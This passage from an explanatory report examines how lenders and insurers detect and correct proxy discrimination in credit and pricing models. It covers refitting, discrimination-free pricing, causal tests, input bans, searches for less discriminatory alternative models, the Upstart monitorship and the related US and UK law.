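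The Board attributed the result mainly to weak correlations between the score's inputs and race. That explanation is doubtful because the score as a whole correlates strongly with race. More likely, the inputs predict repayment about equally well within each racial group. The finding is also nearly two decades old and concerns inputs that describe a person's own borrowing, so it doesn't rule out proxy discrimination in a model that uses addresses or the college someone attended.

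When the Board added age, the weight on the average age of a person's accounts grew instead of shrinking. Account age predicts repayment better among people of the same age than across ages, so leaving age out had reduced its weight. An auditor who looked only for shrinking weights would have missed this proxy effect, which had lowered the scores of people aged 62 or over by about 1.5 points and raised those of people under 30 by about 0.4.

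Tschantz also notes that comparing the usefulness of two inputs can't show which is the proxy if one is a copy of the other. Both predict the outcome equally well, even if only one is close to the cause.

### Objections to using the trait

Refitting raises a legal problem because the lender uses race to set the weights. Two applicants with the same file still get the same prediction, whatever their race, but some people do worse than they would under a model that never used race. In the first row of the table, the predicted rate for the 1,100 people outside the flagged postcode, 800 of them from A, rises from 6.4% to 7.5%. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge them more, and they could claim disparate treatment.

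The lender could reply that their old rate was low only because group membership had leaked into the postcode's weight. That is a good statistical answer, but it isn't clear that a court would accept it. *Race-Aware Algorithms* reports that scholars have begun to question whether fixes that consider race are legal, even though discarding data on race makes bias harder to detect and can make it worse. Mortgage lenders have raised a similar objection to New Jersey's disparate impact rule.

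Most lenders don't have data on the protected trait. If a lender estimated group from addresses alone, everyone in the flagged postcode would get a 78% probability of belonging to group B, and everyone else 27%. The estimate would then carry the same information as the postcode flag, so no model could separate their effects. Adding surnames to the estimate helps, but the test is still weakest for geographic proxies.

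### The insurance version

Insurance researchers have developed a more general form of the same idea. Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich defined it in 2022, and *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) compares three prices. The best-estimate price uses both the inputs and the trait. The unawareness price uses only the inputs. The discrimination-free price averages the best-estimate prices over the trait:

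unawareness price(x) = Σ price(x, d) × P(d | x)

discrimination-free price(x) = Σ price(x, d) × P(d)

Here x is the customer's inputs, d is the trait, and the sum runs over the groups. The formulas differ only in the last term. P(d | x) is each group's share of the people with those inputs, so the unawareness price in effect depends on a guess at the customer's group. P(d) is each group's share of everyone. For the flagged postcode, the first formula gives 5% × 200/900 + 10% × 700/900, or 8.9%, and the second gives 5% × 0.5 + 10% × 0.5, or 7.5%.

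Averaging whole predictions also works when the trait matters more in some places than in others, but the predicted totals may then be wrong. Suppose members of B in the flagged postcode missed payments 12% of the time and everybody else 5%. The second formula would give 8.5% in the postcode and 5% elsewhere, which implies about 132 missed payments among the 2,000 borrowers, when there would actually be 149. A firm that set prices this way would charge too little, so the method lets it weight the groups differently to make the totals match. The choice of weights is a judgement that affects what borrowers pay.

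The same researchers later moved from correcting prices to measuring proxy discrimination. In 2024 they proposed probabilistic measures of unfair differences between risk groups, according to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025). *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) describes their 2026 measures as based on variance. Roughly, a variance-based measure gives the share of the variation in prices that comes from proxy effects. In the original postcode example, it should be 100%, since the predictions vary only because the postcode tracks group. After the employer closes, it should be zero, although B would still face more refusals. A lender could use this measure to compare models, but would need the same trait data as for refitting.

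### Causal paths

A weight that survives refitting may still reflect discrimination. Members of B might have no savings because earlier lenders refused them, and refitting would not reveal that. Causal tests start from a diagram of what affects what. One path might run from group through savings to missed payments, and another from group through landlords' refusals to postcode. The analyst then decides which paths are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues allow every path from the trait to the prediction unless it passes through a variable the analyst has labelled a proxy. Insurance researchers have similarly split a trait's influence on prices by path.

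This is the only approach here that separates acceptable reasons for a gap from unacceptable ones, but the same records can fit more than one causal diagram, as they did with the flagged postcode. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues think a causal model probably can't be written down in most relevant cases, because nobody understands the causes of people's behaviour well enough. They also object that the approach makes firms responsible for inequalities outside their control, but this objection is weaker because a firm can measure the effect of an inequality without accepting blame for it.

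### Whether to ban an input

According to Sharma, most lenders that identify a proxy simply remove it. A ban is easy to check, needs no data on anyone's race, and sometimes makes predictions only slightly worse. Removing education from a model that predicts high incomes in California lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. When the Board dropped its measures of credit-history length, the scores' overall ability to separate good payers from bad fell from 73.0 to 72.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

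*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) proposes legal caps on the total proxy power of a decision tool. It argues that if a model based on zip codes and one based on credit scores cost about the same to use, the lender should choose the one with less proxy power. That is hard to dispute when the models are equally good, but a cap would matter most when they aren't. Enforcing a cap would also require data on protected traits, which a simple ban doesn't need.

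The main argument against banning inputs is that others take their place, as the postcode did when the lender deleted savings. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues conclude that dropping single inputs is often ineffective because the bias may move to the remaining inputs unless the firm excludes every suspect one, which may sharply reduce accuracy.

Bans can also hurt applicants with thin credit files, although the evidence is mixed. A ban on account age would have helped some people with short records. Dropping it from the Board's model raised the average score of recent immigrants with clean files by 6.7 points. Their short US histories had made them look like much younger borrowers, so they had been repaying better than their scores predicted. The Board opposed the ban because account age already had too little weight, and because dropping it moved the scores of 46% of people with clean files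 a point or more in the direction that made predictions worse, and only 30% in the direction that made them better.

When an applicant has a thin credit file, each banned input leaves the lender with less information to distinguish that person from the average thin-file applicant. The Board suggested adding information instead, such as rent and utility payments or credit histories from immigrants' home countries. Unpaid utility bills already lower people's scores, so it seems fair to count the bills they paid on time. But rent and utility payments probably correlate with race as well, and a strict ban on correlated inputs would exclude them.

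A lender can also alter an input instead of deleting it. Sharma trains a second model that uses the other inputs to alter each applicant's value until it reveals little about the group. In the Californian data, altering the education variable kept between half and nine-tenths of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost. However, he found a proxy in those data only after lowering his cut-off from 19 to 3. The altered values also depend on other inputs that may jointly reveal the group. A lender would also struggle to explain a refusal based on an education level that isn't the applicant's own. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues raise the same objection to an older method, which also requires knowing every new applicant's trait.

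In their review, which is research and not guidance to firms, they found no technique that works everywhere and warned that reducing bias on one trait can increase it on another. They consider human oversight important and suggest sending uncertain or high-risk cases to a person, but say firms may have to audit these human reviewers too. They cite a US study of bail decisions in which officials' overrides of an algorithm widened the gap in release rates between Black and White defendants.

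## Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

When a lender deletes a suspect input, the remaining inputs often take its place. The lender can instead compare whole models and choose one that predicts about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Such a model is a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). Lenders, regulators and researchers disagree about how hard a firm must look for one and how much accuracy it must give up.

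### Equally accurate models with unequal effects

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and 70 in each group would repay. One model approves 90 applicants from A, including all 70 who would repay, and 50 from B, all of whom would repay. It makes 20 mistakes in each group, so it classifies 160 of the 200 applicants correctly. In each group, another model approves 60 applicants who would repay and 10 who would not. It also classifies 160 correctly, but it approves 70% of each group.

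Many models predict about equally well but treat individuals and groups differently, because a similar number of mistakes can fall on different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Developers settle on one model through choices such as how to fill in missing data, which inputs to keep and which random number starts the training. A lender that compares models only on accuracy accepts whatever gap between groups the most accurate one has.

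Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model has unequal effects, an equally accurate model with less unequal effects almost always exists. This depends on the model having room to improve. In the earlier example where only savings explain missed payments, a lender that refuses everyone without savings already makes the best predictions its data allow, and no other rule based on those data would be as accurate while refusing fewer members of B. Real credit models have more room to improve, but some of their mistakes come from facts no lender can see, and retraining won't fix those mistakes.

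In a US disparate impact case, the plaintiff has to find the less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues think this makes little sense for software, because the lender has the data, the code and staff who already test many versions for accuracy. They would require a lender that calls its model necessary to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. The plaintiff could still win by producing an alternative that the search missed.

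Some courts once took a similar view. After *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer could not call a practice necessary if an acceptable alternative would serve the same purpose with less racial impact, and other courts followed. But in 1975 the Supreme Court described finding the alternative as the plaintiff's job, and Congress wrote that approach into employment law in 1991. HUD also put the burden on plaintiffs in its 2013 housing rule, reasoning that neither side would then have to prove a negative. A duty to search partly avoids that problem, since a lender would have to prove only what it had tried.

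Black and colleagues would expect a firm to collect or estimate applicants' traits, test for disparities before and after launch, document its search for alternatives, and have a process for deciding when to adopt one. The effort expected would depend on the size of the disparity, the firm's resources and what other firms do. A lender could not count money already spent on the old model as a cost of replacing it.

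### How lenders search

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists in US lending. Most of those who discussed methods relied on "drop-one" analysis, which repeats the input-removal test described earlier for each input in turn. Many thought this no longer worked for complex models.

A lender can also make an input less precise. The online lender Upstart caps some time-related inputs so that they reveal less about whether an applicant is 62 or over. If account age were capped at 20 years, for example, a 45-year-old and a 75-year-old could have the same value.

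Reweighting changes how much each past borrower counts during training. In the first postcode example, 10% of group B and 5% of group A missed payments. The lender could count each person in B who missed payments as 0.75 of a borrower and each one in A as 1.5, then adjust the weights of those who paid to keep each group's total size unchanged. Both groups would then appear to miss payments 7.5% of the time, and the flagged postcode would no longer predict anything. The method can also distort estimates of real risk. In the savings version, people without savings miss payments 14% of the time and people with savings 4%, but in the reweighted data the rates are about 12% and 5%.

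A fairness penalty builds the gap into the training itself. The software minimises

prediction error + μ × gap between approval rates

where a larger μ makes the gap more costly. Take one model with an AUC of 0.780 that approves 60% of one group and 42% of the other, and another with an AUC of 0.774 that approves 59% and 47%. If prediction error means 1 minus the AUC, the totals are 0.220 + 0.18μ and 0.226 + 0.12μ, so the second model wins once μ exceeds 0.1. Adversarial debiasing is a related method in which a separate model analyses the disparities and its feedback steers the training. One engineer in the interviews said that a version of it had far more impact than dropping inputs.

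Lenders can avoid using group data in training by building many models and comparing them afterwards. A few interviewees described building thousands of models with different inputs and settings, then choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the target.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun proposed an exact method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how the method limits the share of good payers refused and the share of bad payers accepted, then uses a mixed-integer program to look for a model with a smaller gap. This kind of program rules out whole sets of weights that can't beat the best model found so far, so it can eventually prove that no better one exists, which random retraining can't do. But the proof would cover only one type of model and one set of past applicants.

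### What the experiments found

Laufer and colleagues tested random retraining on two public datasets, using one to predict which US adults earned over $50,000 and the other to predict which German borrowers were creditworthy. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, either by resampling the training data or by changing the random seed. They then repeatedly sampled up to 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on one batch of people, and measured its performance on another batch.

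These results for the income data come from comparing 100 versions. Utility here is the share of people correctly selected minus a multiple of the share wrongly selected.

| Model | What they varied | Change in gap, percentage points | Change in utility | How often the chosen version had the smallest gap on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
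| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

The random forest performed best and had the largest gap, but the search narrowed its gap least. The search didn't reduce the model's performance, which supports the claim that some disparity can be avoided without a loss in performance, though a reduction of one point or less wouldn't satisfy many critics. On the German data, the gap was already tiny and the search didn't reliably reduce it. The chosen version had the smallest gap on new people only about 1% of the time, roughly as often as a random pick from 100 versions would.

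Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, asked when a firm may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. In their tests on credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th narrowed the gap between groups by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than 10 models were enough. Their rule is to stop when the expected benefit of another model no longer covers its cost. If training a model costs $200 and the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap at $20,000, it should stop once it expects the next model to reduce the gap by less than 0.01 points.

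Their method calculates an upper limit on the expected gain from further retraining, which the firm could show to a court. But the firm decides how much reducing the gap is worth, so a firm that sets this value low can stop searching almost immediately. The calculation also covers only the kind of retraining the firm chose, so trying 60 random seeds would not show the effect of better data.

### How much accuracy a lender has to give up

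In the penalty example, the current model has an AUC of 0.780 (confidence interval 0.772 to 0.788) and approves 60% of one group and 42% of the other, a ratio of 0.70. The alternative has an AUC of 0.774 and approves 59% and 47%, a ratio of 0.80. Suppose also that the lender's previous model had an AUC of 0.765.

| Rule for accepting an alternative | Lowest acceptable AUC | Is 0.774 acceptable? |
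|---|---|---|
| Within two points of the current model | 0.760 | Yes |
| Within one point of the current model | 0.770 | Yes |
| Within the current model's confidence interval | 0.772 | Yes |
| Better than the previous model | Above 0.765 | Yes |
| No loss at all | 0.780 | No |

For every 1,000 applicants in each group, the alternative approves 50 more from the disadvantaged group and 10 fewer from the other. Under the no-loss rule, the lender would reject it because its AUC is 0.006 lower. The lender usually chose the current model because it scored highest on the lender's preferred measure, so few alternatives will match its score.

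Many interviewees in *The Fair Lending Model* described firms that tolerate almost no loss of performance. One outside specialist described modellers who had a model with a KS of 0.50 and would not consider one with 0.49. KS is the largest gap, across all cut-offs, between the share of good payers and the share of bad payers who score below the cut-off. The specialist found this inconsistent, because lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. The previous-model rule follows the same logic, since a lender that was content with 0.765 until recently will struggle to argue that 0.774 can't meet its needs.

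US law has never set a threshold for how much more costly or less effective an alternative can be before a firm may reject it. In 2020 HUD wrote that firms need not bear "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative. Some courts require alternatives to be "equally effective", while others ask only whether they serve the firm's legitimate needs. Before the 2026 change, the test in the official commentary on federal credit rules was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means.

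### Gains that disappear and searches that never end

A firm or plaintiff that compares many models on the same data will tend to choose one whose measured gap is, by chance, smaller than its true gap. Suppose 100 retrained models all have a true gap of 18 points, and chance moves each measurement with a standard deviation of one point. The smallest measured gap will typically be about 15.5 points, but the model that produced it will have a gap of about 18 points among new applicants.

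Laufer and colleagues give a more extreme example. Someone who knows which past borrowers repaid can write a rule that approves exactly those people and every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and produces no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it is useless for lending. They therefore define a less discriminatory alternative as a model that one can reasonably project to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to judge whether the projection is reasonable, partly by asking whether the proposed model is much more complex than the lender's and so more likely to have memorised past data.

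Suppose two models looked identical during development, the lender chose one at random, and the other later turned out to have a smaller gap between groups. A plaintiff could present the other model as a less discriminatory alternative, although the lender had no way to tell the two apart. Laufer and colleagues think courts should use only the data available before launch to decide whether the lender did wrong, which would make it harder for plaintiffs to win with a model built after the event. They think later data are the best guide to which model the lender should use from then on. A court can follow both recommendations only if it treats liability and remedy separately.

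A careful search also rejects some models that would have had smaller gaps on new applicants. In the income experiment, this happened with the random forest more often than not. Laufer and colleagues warn against penalising firms for that, whereas Black and colleagues' 2024 proposal would let a plaintiff use a rejected model as evidence. The two positions are compatible if a court looks at what the lender's tests showed when it rejected the model.

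A lender might instead argue that no equally good model could close the gap. Laufer and colleagues found when arithmetic alone rules one out. With utility defined as the share of good payers accepted minus λ times the share of bad payers accepted, a model with no gap and no loss of utility exists whenever the current model's utility is at or below

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad payers, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each group who would pay, with r₁ the larger. In the running example, each group has 1,000 people, 95% of group 1 and 90% of group 2 would pay, and the threshold with λ = 1 is 1 − (1,000/1,850 × 0.05), or about 0.973. The rule that refuses everyone without savings has a utility of 0.33, far below the threshold, so the lender can't use this calculation to defend it.

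But the result doesn't help the plaintiff much either. It compares the lender's model with one built with knowledge of who will repay, and in this example the lender's data contain no information about repayment beyond what savings provide.

Finding the least discriminatory model is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Laufer and colleagues show that a firm with full information about the population could still get as close as it liked to that model in reasonable time. If the law ignores tiny improvements, the difficulty of finding the exact model is a weak defence. But a real lender has only a sample of applicants, so its own search may not get that close.

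### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search on a working credit model comes from Upstart's dispute with its monitor. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of minority-serving colleges more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. According to Kumar and colleagues, the CFPB had granted Upstart's request in 2017 for a formal assurance against enforcement action. In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

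Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores and started using graduates' average income. It also adjusted those incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A college in the first group whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above that group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the second group whose graduates earn $55,000.

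The monitor found no quantitative evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, sex, national origin or age, though it couldn't rule out proxies formed by combinations of inputs inside the model. The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for searching for less discriminatory alternatives. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", as National Mortgage News reported in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor also found pricing disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none large enough to meet its threshold. However, the parties' joint announcement, Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024), says the monitor found no pricing disparities.

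The monitor then tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs and training settings. Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), says this produced an alternative that had a smaller gap and was probably good enough to use. Upstart had already updated its model, so the monitor recommended the method for future versions instead.

They disagreed about what "good enough" meant. Upstart measures how far its predictions of borrowers' payments miss, so a lower score is better, and it tests each model on several batches of past loans. The monitor calculated how much the current model's average score might vary by chance, and accepted any alternative whose average fell within that range. Upstart compared the two models batch by batch. The AUC example shows how these tests can disagree:

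| Batch of loans | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.792 | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.774 | 0.768 | 0.780 |
| Alternative | 0.786 | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.774 |

The alternative scores lower than the current model on every batch, by 0.005 to 0.007, so the loss of 0.006 is almost certainly real, even though the current model's scores differ by up to 0.024 between batches. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the current model's five scores is 0.772 to 0.788. The monitor used a narrower 68% interval, which here would run from 0.776 to 0.784 and exclude the alternative.

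Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell which model is more accurate. The monitor rightly objected that a real difference can still be too small to matter, but the monitor's interval doesn't measure what matters to a business. With five batches, the interval was 10 points on either side of Upstart's average error score. The monitor calculated that it would shrink to about 5 points with the 15 or more batches that Upstart uses, though it thought 5 points was probably too narrow. A lender that tested its model more thoroughly could therefore have less of an obligation to adopt a less discriminatory one.

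To see whether small losses matter in practice, the monitor trained a simplified baseline and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it beat the baseline on two of the five batches of later loans. This suggests that a lender may be trying to keep an advantage that soon disappears. However, the monitor had chosen which inputs to drop using data that included the later loans, which probably made the alternative look better than it was.

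The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records that Upstart adopted nearly every other recommendation, including the 0.90 trigger for a search. Citing operational costs, Upstart planned to use its new adversarial debiasing method to narrow approval gaps only when the ratio was below 0.80. The alternative in the worked example has a ratio of 47/59, or 0.797, which is just below even Upstart's threshold.

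Black and colleagues' 2024 article cites the monitorship as proof that multiplicity produces usable alternatives. But Relman Colfax wrote that alternatives often perform somewhat worse on the lender's measure. Whether Relman Colfax's alternative performed equally well depends on the interval, which was in dispute.

### Objections to searching

A lender can't look for a model with a smaller racial gap without knowing or estimating applicants' race. Many lenders fear that using race to build a model is itself disparate treatment, so they often keep data on race from the people who build their models. One engineer interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that modellers would learn only that they had to change a model, without seeing the test results. Another firm lets modellers run an automatic estimate of bias, but limits how often they can do so. A lawyer there explained that 150 runs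 could become "a backhanded way of getting to the demographic information".

Black and colleagues (2024) reply that choosing between finished models involves no decision about any individual's race, since every applicant faces the same model. They contrast this with the college admissions programmes that the Supreme Court struck down in *Students for Fair Admissions*, where race could tip the decision on a particular applicant. The distinction is reasonable, but it protects some search methods better than others. Black and colleagues concede that training a model to equalise approval rates may raise legal concerns, and those concerns would also apply to penalties and reweighting. Many of the lending specialists interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* thought lenders would need newer methods like these for complex models, so a cautious lender may end up using the least effective search.

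Sceptics also object that a search could go on forever. The stopping rule prevents this for retraining, and adding a measure of disparity to the comparisons that developers already make should take little extra work. The Upstart monitor took most of two years to identify an alternative, but that is a poor guide to the effort a lender would need, because the monitor had to work around elaborate safeguards for confidential data.

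AUC may be the wrong metric, because it measures how well a model ranks everyone, while profit depends on who falls on each side of the cut-off. Suppose 8,000 people from the larger group and 2,000 from the smaller one apply to the lender in the worked example. The current model approves 5,640 of them and the alternative 5,660. If the lender earns $400 on each good loan, loses $5,000 on each default, and 5.0% of the current model's borrowers default, it makes about $733,000. With the alternative, it would make about $736,000 if the default rate stayed at 5.0%, but $705,000 if the rate rose to 5.1%. An AUC of 0.774 is consistent with either default rate.

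A tolerance stated in AUC points can therefore be too generous or too strict, and a forecast in dollars would be more informative. Lenders could also abuse the choice of measure by defining performance so narrowly that no alternative passes. Black and colleagues' 2024 proposal would require lenders to justify their definitions. The choice of measure mattered at Upstart. The monitor found its own alternative almost indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting defaults alone, but Upstart's measure also covered early repayment.

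Some of the additional people approved will default, which can leave them with debts and a damaged credit record. The alternative in the example approves 50 more people per 1,000 in the disadvantaged group. If 12% of them defaulted, six would be worse off and 44 would repay a loan they could not otherwise have had. Holding overall accuracy steady doesn't fully prevent this harm, because fewer defaults in one group can offset extra defaults in the other.

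Relman Colfax said it would not recommend an alternative that was meaningfully less accurate at predicting risk for a protected group. This safeguard is sensible, but the firm never checked whether the alternative it found met this standard. Upstart's data also covered only borrowers the company had approved, so they gave little information about how newly approved applicants would fare.

Reducing one group's disparity can increase another's. An engineer interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* described having to check a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups. Relman Colfax's conditions ruled out any alternative that created a significant new disparity for another group, which protects those groups but leaves fewer models to choose from.

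### Who still requires a search

Until recently, federal examiners gave US lenders the strongest reason to search. A lawyer interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that examiners expected the firm to look for alternatives and document the effort, and that avoiding "an unpleasant fair lending exam" mattered more than the risk of lawsuits. The CFPB had called rigorous searches a critical part of compliance. Since July 2026, however, its credit rules have not recognised the effects test, which gave such searches a legal purpose. One outside specialist said that lenders test their models "because they're afraid of regulation." If so, many will now test less, at least for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

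Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neither statute expressly requires a firm to search for alternatives in advance, but a firm that has documented a search will find it easier to answer a plaintiff who proposes another model.

Some state law goes further. New Jersey's contested 2025 rule requires businesses in housing and home lending to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, which will be hard for a business that has never looked for one.

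Every state also has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, though seven exempt most lenders (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic UDAP*). Many of these laws resemble the federal test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups would be good evidence that the benefits don't outweigh the harm, but the test doesn't require lenders to look for one.

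In Britain, a lender that had never compared its model with a less harmful one would struggle to show that its model was proportionate, much as Hillingdon council struggled to justify its residence rule.
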